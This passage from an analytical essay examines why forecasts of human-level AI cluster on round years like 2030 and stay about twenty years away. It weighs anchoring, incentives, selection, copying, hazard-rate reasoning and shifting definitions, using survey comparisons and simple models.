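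Differences between AI forecasters are also much larger than the rounding. Adamczewski calculates that the middle half of experts in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of full automation by 2048. A critic of *The case for AGI by 2030* cites a median of 2081 from one survey of superforecasters, which is 34 years later than the 2047 that the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters gave, though the definitions differ.

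Rounding matters more when somebody asks what share of experts expect human-level AI by a certain date. *Coarsening-adjusted estimators for finite-population indicators* (2026) warns that it becomes important when people use survey results to monitor targets defined by thresholds. Suppose 40 of 100 experts give dates before 2050, 20 say 2050 and 40 give later dates. One journalist could report that 40% expect human-level AI before 2050, and another that 60% expect it by 2050. Both would be right, but the 20 who said 2050 may have meant "around mid-century" and had no view on whether it would arrive before or after 2050.

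Rounding also matters more when the predicted date is close. In late 2026, rounding 2028 up to 2030 doubles the horizon from two years to four. That would make a big difference to someone deciding what to do before human-level AI arrives, whereas rounding 2048 to 2050 would hardly affect their plans.

### Is there a reason to say 2030?

Unlike 2040 and 2050, the year 2030 has a specific argument behind it. AI has improved partly because companies have used more and more computation to train it, which they can't keep increasing at the same rate forever. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes a claim that the biggest training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they run into power and other limits, "likely well within a decade from now".

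The money would run out quickly too. If a training run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year, a run will cost $243 billion after five years and about $2.2 trillion after seven. Long before the cost exceeds the world's output, investors will want evidence that the next run will pay for itself. If the systems built by then are not good enough to earn that money, spending growth will have to slow.

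We can check how well this fits 2030. If we take better algorithms out of the 10.7-fold yearly growth that Alexander cited from Epoch, about 3.6-fold a year remains from spending and hardware. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase takes

ln(10,000)/ln(3.6) ≈ 7.2 years,

which from 2025 leads to 2032. If computation grows fivefold a year, the limit comes at the end of 2030, and if it only triples, in 2033. So "around 2030" is a rounded version of a range, but not a very wide one. Even if the limit is ten times higher or lower than 10,000, the date moves by less than two years.

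This argument is only about when growth in computation will slow. Using it to date human-level AI also requires believing that computation is the main source of progress and that the remaining growth has a good chance of being enough. If better algorithms can make up for slower growth in computation, the slowdown is no reason to single out 2030.

The argument implies that the hazard rate, the chance that human-level AI arrives in the coming year if it has not arrived already, is high until about 2030 and lower afterwards. Someone can accept the argument without having a median date of 2030. Suppose several forecasters at the end of 2026 agree that the hazard rate will fall to 3% a year after 2030, but disagree about how high it is until then.

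| Hazard rate from 2027 to 2030 | Median date |
|---|---|
| 24% | 2029 |
| 20% | 2030 |
| 16% | 2030 |
| 12% | 2036 |
| 8% | 2042 |

The rates are invented, but the pattern is general. Forecasters who put the probability of human-level AI by 2030 below 50% get median dates well into the 2030s or 2040s, because after 2030 the cumulative probability takes many more years to reach 50%. Very few should get 2031 or 2032. Under this argument, the number of median dates should drop sharply after 2030, but there is no reason for 2029 to be unpopular.

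2030 is also a convenient cutoff for forecasts. Governments and companies set many of their targets for that year, and researchers routinely include it when they compare AI forecasts. Epoch AI, for example, compares the probabilities that forecasts give for 2030, 2050 and 2100. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* concludes that human-level AI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion.

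Giving a probability that human-level AI will arrive by 2030 is different from predicting that it will arrive in 2030. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists a 31% chance by 2030 from the forecasting group Samotsvety and a chance of about 1% from the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Neither group was saying that 2030 was the likely year, and the superforecasters thought arrival by then was very unlikely. If a journalist or a compiler of predictions records both as "forecasts for 2030", the year will look like a more common prediction than it is.

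The year 2030 seems to have been popular before anyone worried about the power supply for today's training runs. Vinge gave it as his outer limit in 1993. It was also the median of Armstrong's dates for the MIRI list, both before and after AI Impacts cut about a third of the entries. We would expect the median to stay the same if many of the dates were exactly 2030, although this could also happen by chance. Some earlier forecasters had their own arguments based on computer hardware, so the year's early popularity doesn't prove that people chose it out of habit.

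The simplest way to tell whether people are rounding or following the argument about resources would be to compare 2030 with the neighbouring years. If they are rounding, 2030 should be much more common than both 2029 and 2031. If they are following the argument, 2029 should be roughly as common as 2030, and the drop should come afterwards. Researchers would need to let people enter any year and publish the individual answers. They would need several hundred answers, because only a minority of people give dates this close.

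Surveyors could also ask each person for the chance of human-level AI arriving in each year from 2027 to 2040. Somebody who accepts the argument about resources should give lower yearly chances once growth slows, while somebody who picked 2030 as a convenient number has no reason to. Asking the same people again after new evidence about the limits would also help. If engineers found that the power supply could support rapid growth until 2035, people who had relied on that limit should change their yearly chances for the early 2030s. People who use 2030 as a default would probably keep it until that year was close, then switch to 2035 for reasons unrelated to the power supply.

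## What could keep the predicted distance constant

A preference for round years can't by itself keep the predicted arrival of human-level AI about twenty years away, because a round date such as 2030 gets a year closer every year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls a constant distance "moving horizon" bias and warns that the evidence for it comes from a limited dataset. The term "bias" implies that the forecasters are making a mistake. They may be starting from a convenient number, choosing dates that suit them or copying one another, but someone who reasons well from very little information could also say "twenty years" decade after decade.

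### Anchoring on the present or on a familiar distance

Few people have a method for working out when human-level AI will arrive. Without one, a forecaster might start from today and add years until the date no longer seems absurdly soon. Forecasters who do this will tend to settle on the earliest date they would accept, which gets later as time passes. A forecaster might also start from a stock figure, such as twenty years, and keep it for lack of a strong reason to change it. Either habit would keep the predicted distance roughly constant without the forecaster noticing.

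The experiments by LeBoeuf and Shafir support the idea that people count forward from today. People who counted in larger units gave higher estimates, as we would expect if they took a similar number of steps whatever the unit. This suggests that someone who thinks about AI in decades will give a later date than someone who thinks in years. Warning people about adjusting too little reduced the effect. LeBoeuf and Shafir could not observe the anchoring itself, only answers that it would explain.

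Nobody appears to have directly tested how anchors affect predicted AI dates. The closest evidence compares people asked for years with people asked for probabilities. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that answers given as probabilities implied later dates, both among AI experts in 2016 and among workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. AI Impacts calls the evidence modest and had not seen the effect elsewhere, although *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites earlier forecasting research that found differences between the two question formats.

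Mechanical Turk workers showed the same effect, so it probably comes from how people handle such questions and not from anything peculiar to AI researchers. Stopping too soon would also produce an effect in this direction. But LeBoeuf and Shafir compared "how many days" with "on what date", which is a different contrast from the one in the AI surveys, so the surveys don't replicate their result.

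The scenarios described in a questionnaire can also act as anchors. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to consider slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* objects that even the slow scenario describes something close to general AI, with robots in some homes that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Experts who took the three scenarios as the range of reasonable opinion could have moved their own dates earlier. The panel's median forecast in 2026 was 2050, which suggests that any such effect was not overwhelming.

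Better indirect evidence suggests that researchers' dates once had little to do with their view of progress. The economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers how far their own areas had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. Most said 10% of the way or less, and they tended to say that progress wasn't accelerating. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 online discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, translates such answers into a wait of about 200 years. Yet surveys at the time gave median dates of 2040 and 2050. By 2023, extrapolating from answers to a similar AI Impacts question gave 19 years, close to the 24 years that researchers gave when asked about the date. Hanson's survey was small and informal, so the 200-year figure is rough, but it's hard to see how researchers who believed it could have calculated a date in the 2040s.

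The researchers whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed twice show a similar disconnect. Between 2016 and 2019, their forecasts for nearer milestones moved substantially towards the present, apparently because they had noticed faster progress, but their forecasts for human-level AI did not change significantly. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would a belief that the milestones revealed little about the remaining problems. The evidence is suggestive at most, because only about 40 people answered the milestone questions twice and only some of the shifts were significant.

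The public's answers count against the anchoring explanation, because if twenty years were a stock figure that everybody knows, laypeople should use it too. The research group Convergence Analysis describes two public surveys from 2023. In one, 1,099 Americans gave median answers of two years for artificial general intelligence and five years for human-level AI. In the other, the median answer of 2,000 British adults was the decade from 2030 to 2039, 7 to 16 years away. Five years is also a familiar distance, so each group could have its own stock figure, but then anchoring doesn't explain why experts would settle on twenty.

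Some well-known forecasters have also changed their predictions by a lot. Convergence Analysis notes that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio used to expect human-level AI in "decades to centuries", but by 2023 was 90% confident that it would take 5 to 20 years. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, used to estimate 20 to 50 years and later said "20 years away or less". Bengio's change is hard to reconcile with adjusting too little. Hinton's is less clear, because both of his estimates include 20 years.

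### Dates that suit the forecaster

Armstrong and Sotala described an explanation based on incentives, in which forecasters who predict a date 15 to 25 years away get credit now and can't be proved wrong during their careers. Bostrom made much the same point in his book when he called twenty years a "sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change".

Incentives could keep the predicted distance constant without anybody lying. A researcher who thinks human-level AI is 15 to 60 years away might mention the early part of that range to a publisher or funder because it gets a better response. The rewards depend on how far away the date is, so the researcher's public prediction would stay the same number of years away as time passed.

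The trouble is that incentives could explain almost any horizon. Suppose the attention that a prediction earns is worth *B* at a distance of zero and halves with every ten years of distance. Suppose the embarrassment of a failed prediction would cost *C* at a distance of zero and halves every five years, because people forget. A forecaster who predicts AI in *h* years then gains

*B* × 2^(−*h*/10) − *C* × 2^(−*h*/5),

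which is largest when *h* = 10 × log₂(2*C*/*B*). If the potential embarrassment *C* is twice the potential attention *B*, the most rewarding horizon is 20 years. If they are equal, it's 10 years, and if the embarrassment is four times as large, it's 30. Nobody has measured these quantities, so a critic can choose values to fit whatever forecasters say.

*Superintelligence Reading Group 2* warns about this temptation and suggests checking stories about incentives by asking what date a purely selfish forecaster would choose. One participant compared AI forecasters with economists at banks, many of whom think explicitly about how a forecast will affect their own standing. Few people track economists' long-term predictions, and being wrong several times rarely does much damage to a career. Yet their long-term forecasts usually cover about five years, and the participant had never seen an explicit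 one for more than ten. Economists have a reason to make many short-term forecasts, since they can later draw attention to the ones that came true, and AI commentators could do the same.

Concern for their reputations can also lead researchers to predict later dates. According to the reading group, Nils Nilsson pointed out that AI researchers are wary of the field's past predictions and try to stay respectable, for instance by focusing on "weak AI" (programs with limited abilities).

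If forecasters chose dates that fall after they retire, their horizons should get shorter with age. Someone who plans to retire at 65 needs a horizon of 30 years at age 35, but only 10 years at 55. The near-zero correlation between age and horizon in AI Impacts' edited list is therefore evidence against the retirement explanation. It doesn't rule out that forecasters choose dates far enough away for audiences to forget the prediction, if that takes about the same time for every forecaster.

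Anonymous surveys also test this explanation, because respondents gain nothing personally from an exciting answer. The median answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was exactly 20 years, which shows that the familiar distance can appear without public rewards. AI Impacts considers the evidence weak for the specific claim that people choose a fixed distance to make exciting predictions that are hard to check.

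### Who speaks up

Even if every forecaster gives an honest and independent date, some dates are more likely to be published than others. AI Impacts describes several reasons in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*. People are more inclined to voice a belief when they expect others to disagree with it. A Google search, for instance, turns up more pages claiming that homeopathy works than pages denying it, although believers are probably not the majority. For AI, this tendency would favor very distant dates as well as very close ones. But someone who expects human-level AI in ten years also has more reason to worry about it, and to write a book about it, than someone who expects it in a hundred.

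A collection of predictions can skew early even when people who expect AI later also write about the future. In AI Impacts' example, ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others have no reason to, so someone who collects predictions from all ten books will find only the early ones.

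Selection could also keep the average published horizon constant, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that for every year from 1970 to 2150, one person expects AI to arrive in that year and never revises the date. In any given year, only people whose date is 10 to 30 years away think their prediction is worth publishing. The average published horizon will then be 20 years in every year from 1960 to 2120.

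This problem should be smaller in surveys. Respondents usually decide to take part before seeing the questions, and then answer them by default. Answering takes little effort and is usually anonymous, and a larger share of those invited take part than would ever volunteer a public prediction. AI Impacts therefore compared the median dates from surveys with those from public statements by similar people. The surveys included one by Bainbridge in 2005, a poll at the 2006 conference AI@50, and one by Klein in 2011.

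| Survey | Similar people's public statements | Survey median | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel's interviews, AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel's interviews, AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 conference | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| Winter Intelligence conference | 2033–2062 | 2050 | Within range |
| Klein | 2030–2062 | 2050 | Within range |
| AI@50 | 2051–2062 | 2056 | Within range |
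| Bainbridge | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

AI Impacts describes the gap as "on the order of a decade" in one place and as less than a decade in another. Both are fair readings. The four numerical differences average just under ten years, or less than six if the three surveys within range are counted as zero.

The individual comparisons are less reliable than they look in the table. Kruel's interviews appear on both sides because AI Impacts counted them as both surveys and statements. Their AGI researchers are also the clearest exception, with a survey date two years earlier than the public one. At AI@50, 82% of people said more than 50 years or never, so the true median was later than 2056 and may have been later than the whole comparison range. In Klein's survey, by contrast, the median answer was between 2030 and 2050, and AI Impacts used 2050.

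The largest difference, 23 years for Bainbridge, depends on a date of 2062 for public statements by "others", a very small group. Elsewhere in the same analysis, AI Impacts gives 2101 as the median for statements by "others" since 2000, which would make Bainbridge's respondents 16 years *earlier* than the people who spoke publicly. Public statements plausibly lean early, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

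People with optimistic views are also more likely to enter the field. In AI Impacts' edited list, researchers working on general AI expected human-level AI 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* observes that their predictions resemble the more optimistic half of the other researchers' predictions, and suggests that this kind of selection shifts predictions by roughly a few decades at most. That limit assumes the whole difference comes from selection, but people who work on general AI may instead understand its prospects better.

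Selection better explains why published dates are close than why they would stay equally close. The example with one person per year works only if the window of publishable dates stays the same and there are always people to fill it. A bias of about a decade is also too small to explain the changes in surveys, where AI Impacts' horizon fell from 45 years to 18.

### Shared reading and copying

In a 2012 online discussion of Armstrong and Sotala's paper, Gwern Branwen wondered whether the cluster of dates might be an emerging expert consensus that non-experts were following. Another participant, who seems to have known the predictions well, disagreed, saying that forecasters very rarely quoted one another and that when they mentioned Kurzweil, they usually said he was wrong.

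Branwen replied that people can influence each other without leaving citations. He had been compiling predictions of that year's US election, and knew from the forecasters' blogs and Twitter accounts that they were all reading each other. Anybody who saw only the prediction pages would have thought that the forecasters had reached similar numbers independently. He could think of only one test of the consensus idea, which was to wait and see whether experts' predictions still clustered around 2040 in the 2020s and 2030s.

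The results so far are mixed. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave an overall median of 2040 at about the time of Branwen's proposal. The predicted date in AI Impacts' surveys went from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in 2024. The latest date is very close to the one Branwen proposed to watch, but a stable consensus would not have moved to 2061 in between. The two sets of surveys also used different definitions and respondents, so some of the movement may not be a change of opinion.

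If people copied a date such as 2040, the predicted distance would shrink as that date approached. Copying would keep the distance constant only if people repeated a phrase like "about twenty years" or followed a leading forecaster who kept moving the date later.

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) suggests that everything people know about the subject may come from the same ten or so people, while everyone treats everyone else's view as independent. In a follow-up survey, *Deference on AI timelines* (2023), 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong named up to three people or groups they deferred to. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky were the next most common. The survey's organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano,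 Karnofsky and the biological anchors report together because their views depend on similar assumptions or arguments.

The survey could understate copying. People may prefer to say that they formed their own view, and someone who follows a lesser-known forecaster may be following Cotra indirectly. A commenter on the earlier post argued that when an expert gives a date with technical reasons, listeners may think the reasons persuaded them when the expert's standing did. On the other hand, anyone could answer the survey, and people on these two forums discuss Cotra's report at length. Her prominence there doesn't show that she influenced the machine learning researchers who answer AI Impacts' surveys.

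Hidden copying makes a shared date look more certain than it is. Another commenter cited a result that a person with no other evidence should multiply their odds by those of someone they trust. If two people each put the odds of human-level AI by 2050 at 2 to 1 in favor, they would both move to 4 to 1, raising their probability from 67% to 80%. If they had both taken their odds from the same report, they would be counting its evidence twice.

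Forecasters can reduce this problem by separating their own estimate from the views they adopt from others. In the discussion of Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, one forecaster gave about a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and added that deferring to other experts would not make the estimated date much later.

Convergence Analysis found that most recent median forecasts were for 10 to 40 years ahead, and advised caution about the similarity because of Platt's law and information cascades, in which people adopt a view because others already hold it. However, forecasters also read the same news about AI, and people persuaded by the same good argument will reach similar dates without merely copying each other. Information cascades also don't explain where the first forecasters got a figure such as "twenty years".

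### An honest forecaster who knows very little

If human-level AI depends on a discovery that is equally likely in any year, the hazard rate *h* is constant, and the chance that AI has not arrived after *t* years is e^(−*ht*).

Now suppose *n* years pass without it. The chance of waiting at least another *t* years is

e^(−*h*(*n*+*t*)) / e^(−*hn*) = e^(−*ht*).

The *n* has disappeared, so the time already spent waiting makes no difference. The median wait is the value of *t* at which this chance equals one half:

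*t* = ln 2 / *h* = 0.693 / *h*.

With a constant hazard rate of 3.5% a year, the median wait for human-level AI is 19.8 years. A forecaster who believed that rate would be right to say "about twenty years" in 1960, 1990 and 2020, and repeating the estimate would not mean they were postponing their prediction.

A long wait would not necessarily refute them either. If the rate had been 3.5% a year since the Dartmouth conference in 1956, the chance of no human-level AI by 2012 would have been e^(−0.035×56), or about 14%, which is mildly surprising. The same wait would count much more strongly against somebody who had always said "ten years", because it had only about a 2% chance at the rate their forecast implies.

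This forecaster is ignorant of the date but already knows the rate, and it's unclear how anyone could know it for something that has never happened. A person who doesn't know the rate should learn from the wait. Say they begin by treating all rates as equally plausible. Each year without AI makes high rates less believable, and after *n* years the weight on a rate *h* is *n*e^(−*hn*). To find the chance of no arrival in the next *t* years, we average over all the rates:

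∫₀^∞ *n*e^(−*hn*) e^(−*ht*) d*h* = *n*/(*n* + *t*).

The chance of arrival within *t* more years is therefore *t*/(*n* + *t*). It reaches one half when *t* = *n*, so the median wait equals the time already spent waiting. Counting from 1956, the median wait is 20 years in 1976 and 56 years in 2012. The predicted date therefore moves from 1996 to 2068, or two years later for every year that passes, compared with one year later under a constant horizon.

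Most people would be somewhere between knowing the rate and knowing nothing about it. We can describe their initial beliefs about the rate with a gamma distribution. If its standard deviation is 1/√*k* times its average and the first forecast is 20 years, then after *n* years in which AI hasn't arrived and no other evidence has appeared, the horizon is 20 + *n*(2^(1/*k*) − 1) years.

| Initial spread in the rate | First forecast | After 25 years | After 50 years |
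|---|---|---|---|
| None (rate known) | 20 years | 20 years | 20 years |
| 32% | 20 years | 22 years | 24 years |
| 71% | 20 years | 30 years | 41 years |
| 100% | 20 years | 45 years | 70 years |

So a forecaster can be wrong about the rate by about a third and still have a nearly constant horizon. With much more uncertainty than that, the horizon should lengthen noticeably over a career. A change from 20 years to 24 might not be visible in the scattered predictions of the MIRI list, but a change from 20 to 70 would be easy to see.

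A constant horizon is therefore rational if the hazard rate stays the same, the forecaster knows it fairly well, and nothing else they learn changes their estimate of it. The last assumption is the hardest to defend, because computers have become vastly cheaper since 1956 and far more people work on AI. Even without that assumption, the horizon could stay about the same, because encouraging progress should shorten it while continued waiting lengthens it, and the two effects could roughly cancel.

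The constant-rate model also implies a wide range of arrival dates. At 3.5% a year, the middle half of the probability stretches from 8 to 40 years ahead, and there is only about a 17% chance of arrival between 15 and 25 years. The model therefore doesn't justify confidence that AI will arrive in 15 to 25 years. Old public statements rarely include ranges, so it is difficult to tell an ignorant but careful forecaster from one who is repeating a phrase.

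### When the standard rises

A forecaster's horizon can also stay constant because "human-level AI" comes to mean something harder. A forecaster might estimate the gap between today's machines and human-level AI, then divide it by the current speed of progress. If their standard rises as fast as machines improve, the gap stays the same and so does the number of years. If it rises half as fast, their horizon shrinks by only half a year per year.

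Raising the standard can be sensible, for example after a machine won at chess but could do nothing else. But forecasters don't all raise it at the same time. In the 2025 discussion of *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, one commenter noted that some people already called OpenAI's model o3 "AGI", which means their horizon was zero. The commenter put the chance of AGI by 2035, under the commenter's own definition, well below one in 10,000.

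A harder definition doesn't always come with a later predicted date. Convergence Analysis notes that expert surveys from 2018 and 2019 gave dates of 2068 and 2060 for machines slightly less capable than those defined in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which gave 2047. The developments researchers saw between the surveys apparently affected their answers more than the wording did. AI Impacts also kept its definition the same while the predicted distance shrank, so if researchers were privately raising their standards, machines were improving faster than those standards rose.

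### What each explanation predicts

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and different ones could apply to different people. But they lead to different expectations about evidence that researchers could collect.

| Explanation | The same person, asked years later | Anonymous surveys | Experts and laypeople | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on today or a familiar distance | About the same distance | Clustering remains and depends on how the question is put | Similar distances if they share a stock figure | Dates move too little |
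| Incentives | The same distance in public | Clustering weakens | Clustering mainly among people who gain from attention | Public dates move only if the rewards change |
| Selection | The person may keep the same date | Later dates than in public statements | Depends on who has a reason to speak in each group | Different people speak up |
| Copying | The person follows whoever they copied | Clustering among people who read the same sources | Laypeople follow prominent experts after a delay | Many dates move together when a leading forecaster moves |
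| Honest ignorance, known constant rate | The same distance, with a wide range | The same distance as in public | Similar distances if they have the same information | Large moves if the evidence changes the rate |
| Honest ignorance, unknown rate | A longer distance if there is no other evidence | The same lengthening as in public | Similar distances if they have the same information | Waiting lengthens the horizon and progress can shorten it |
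| A rising standard | The same distance, to a more capable machine | Clustering weakens if the survey keeps a precise definition | Different distances if they use different standards | Progress raises the standard, so the date moves later |
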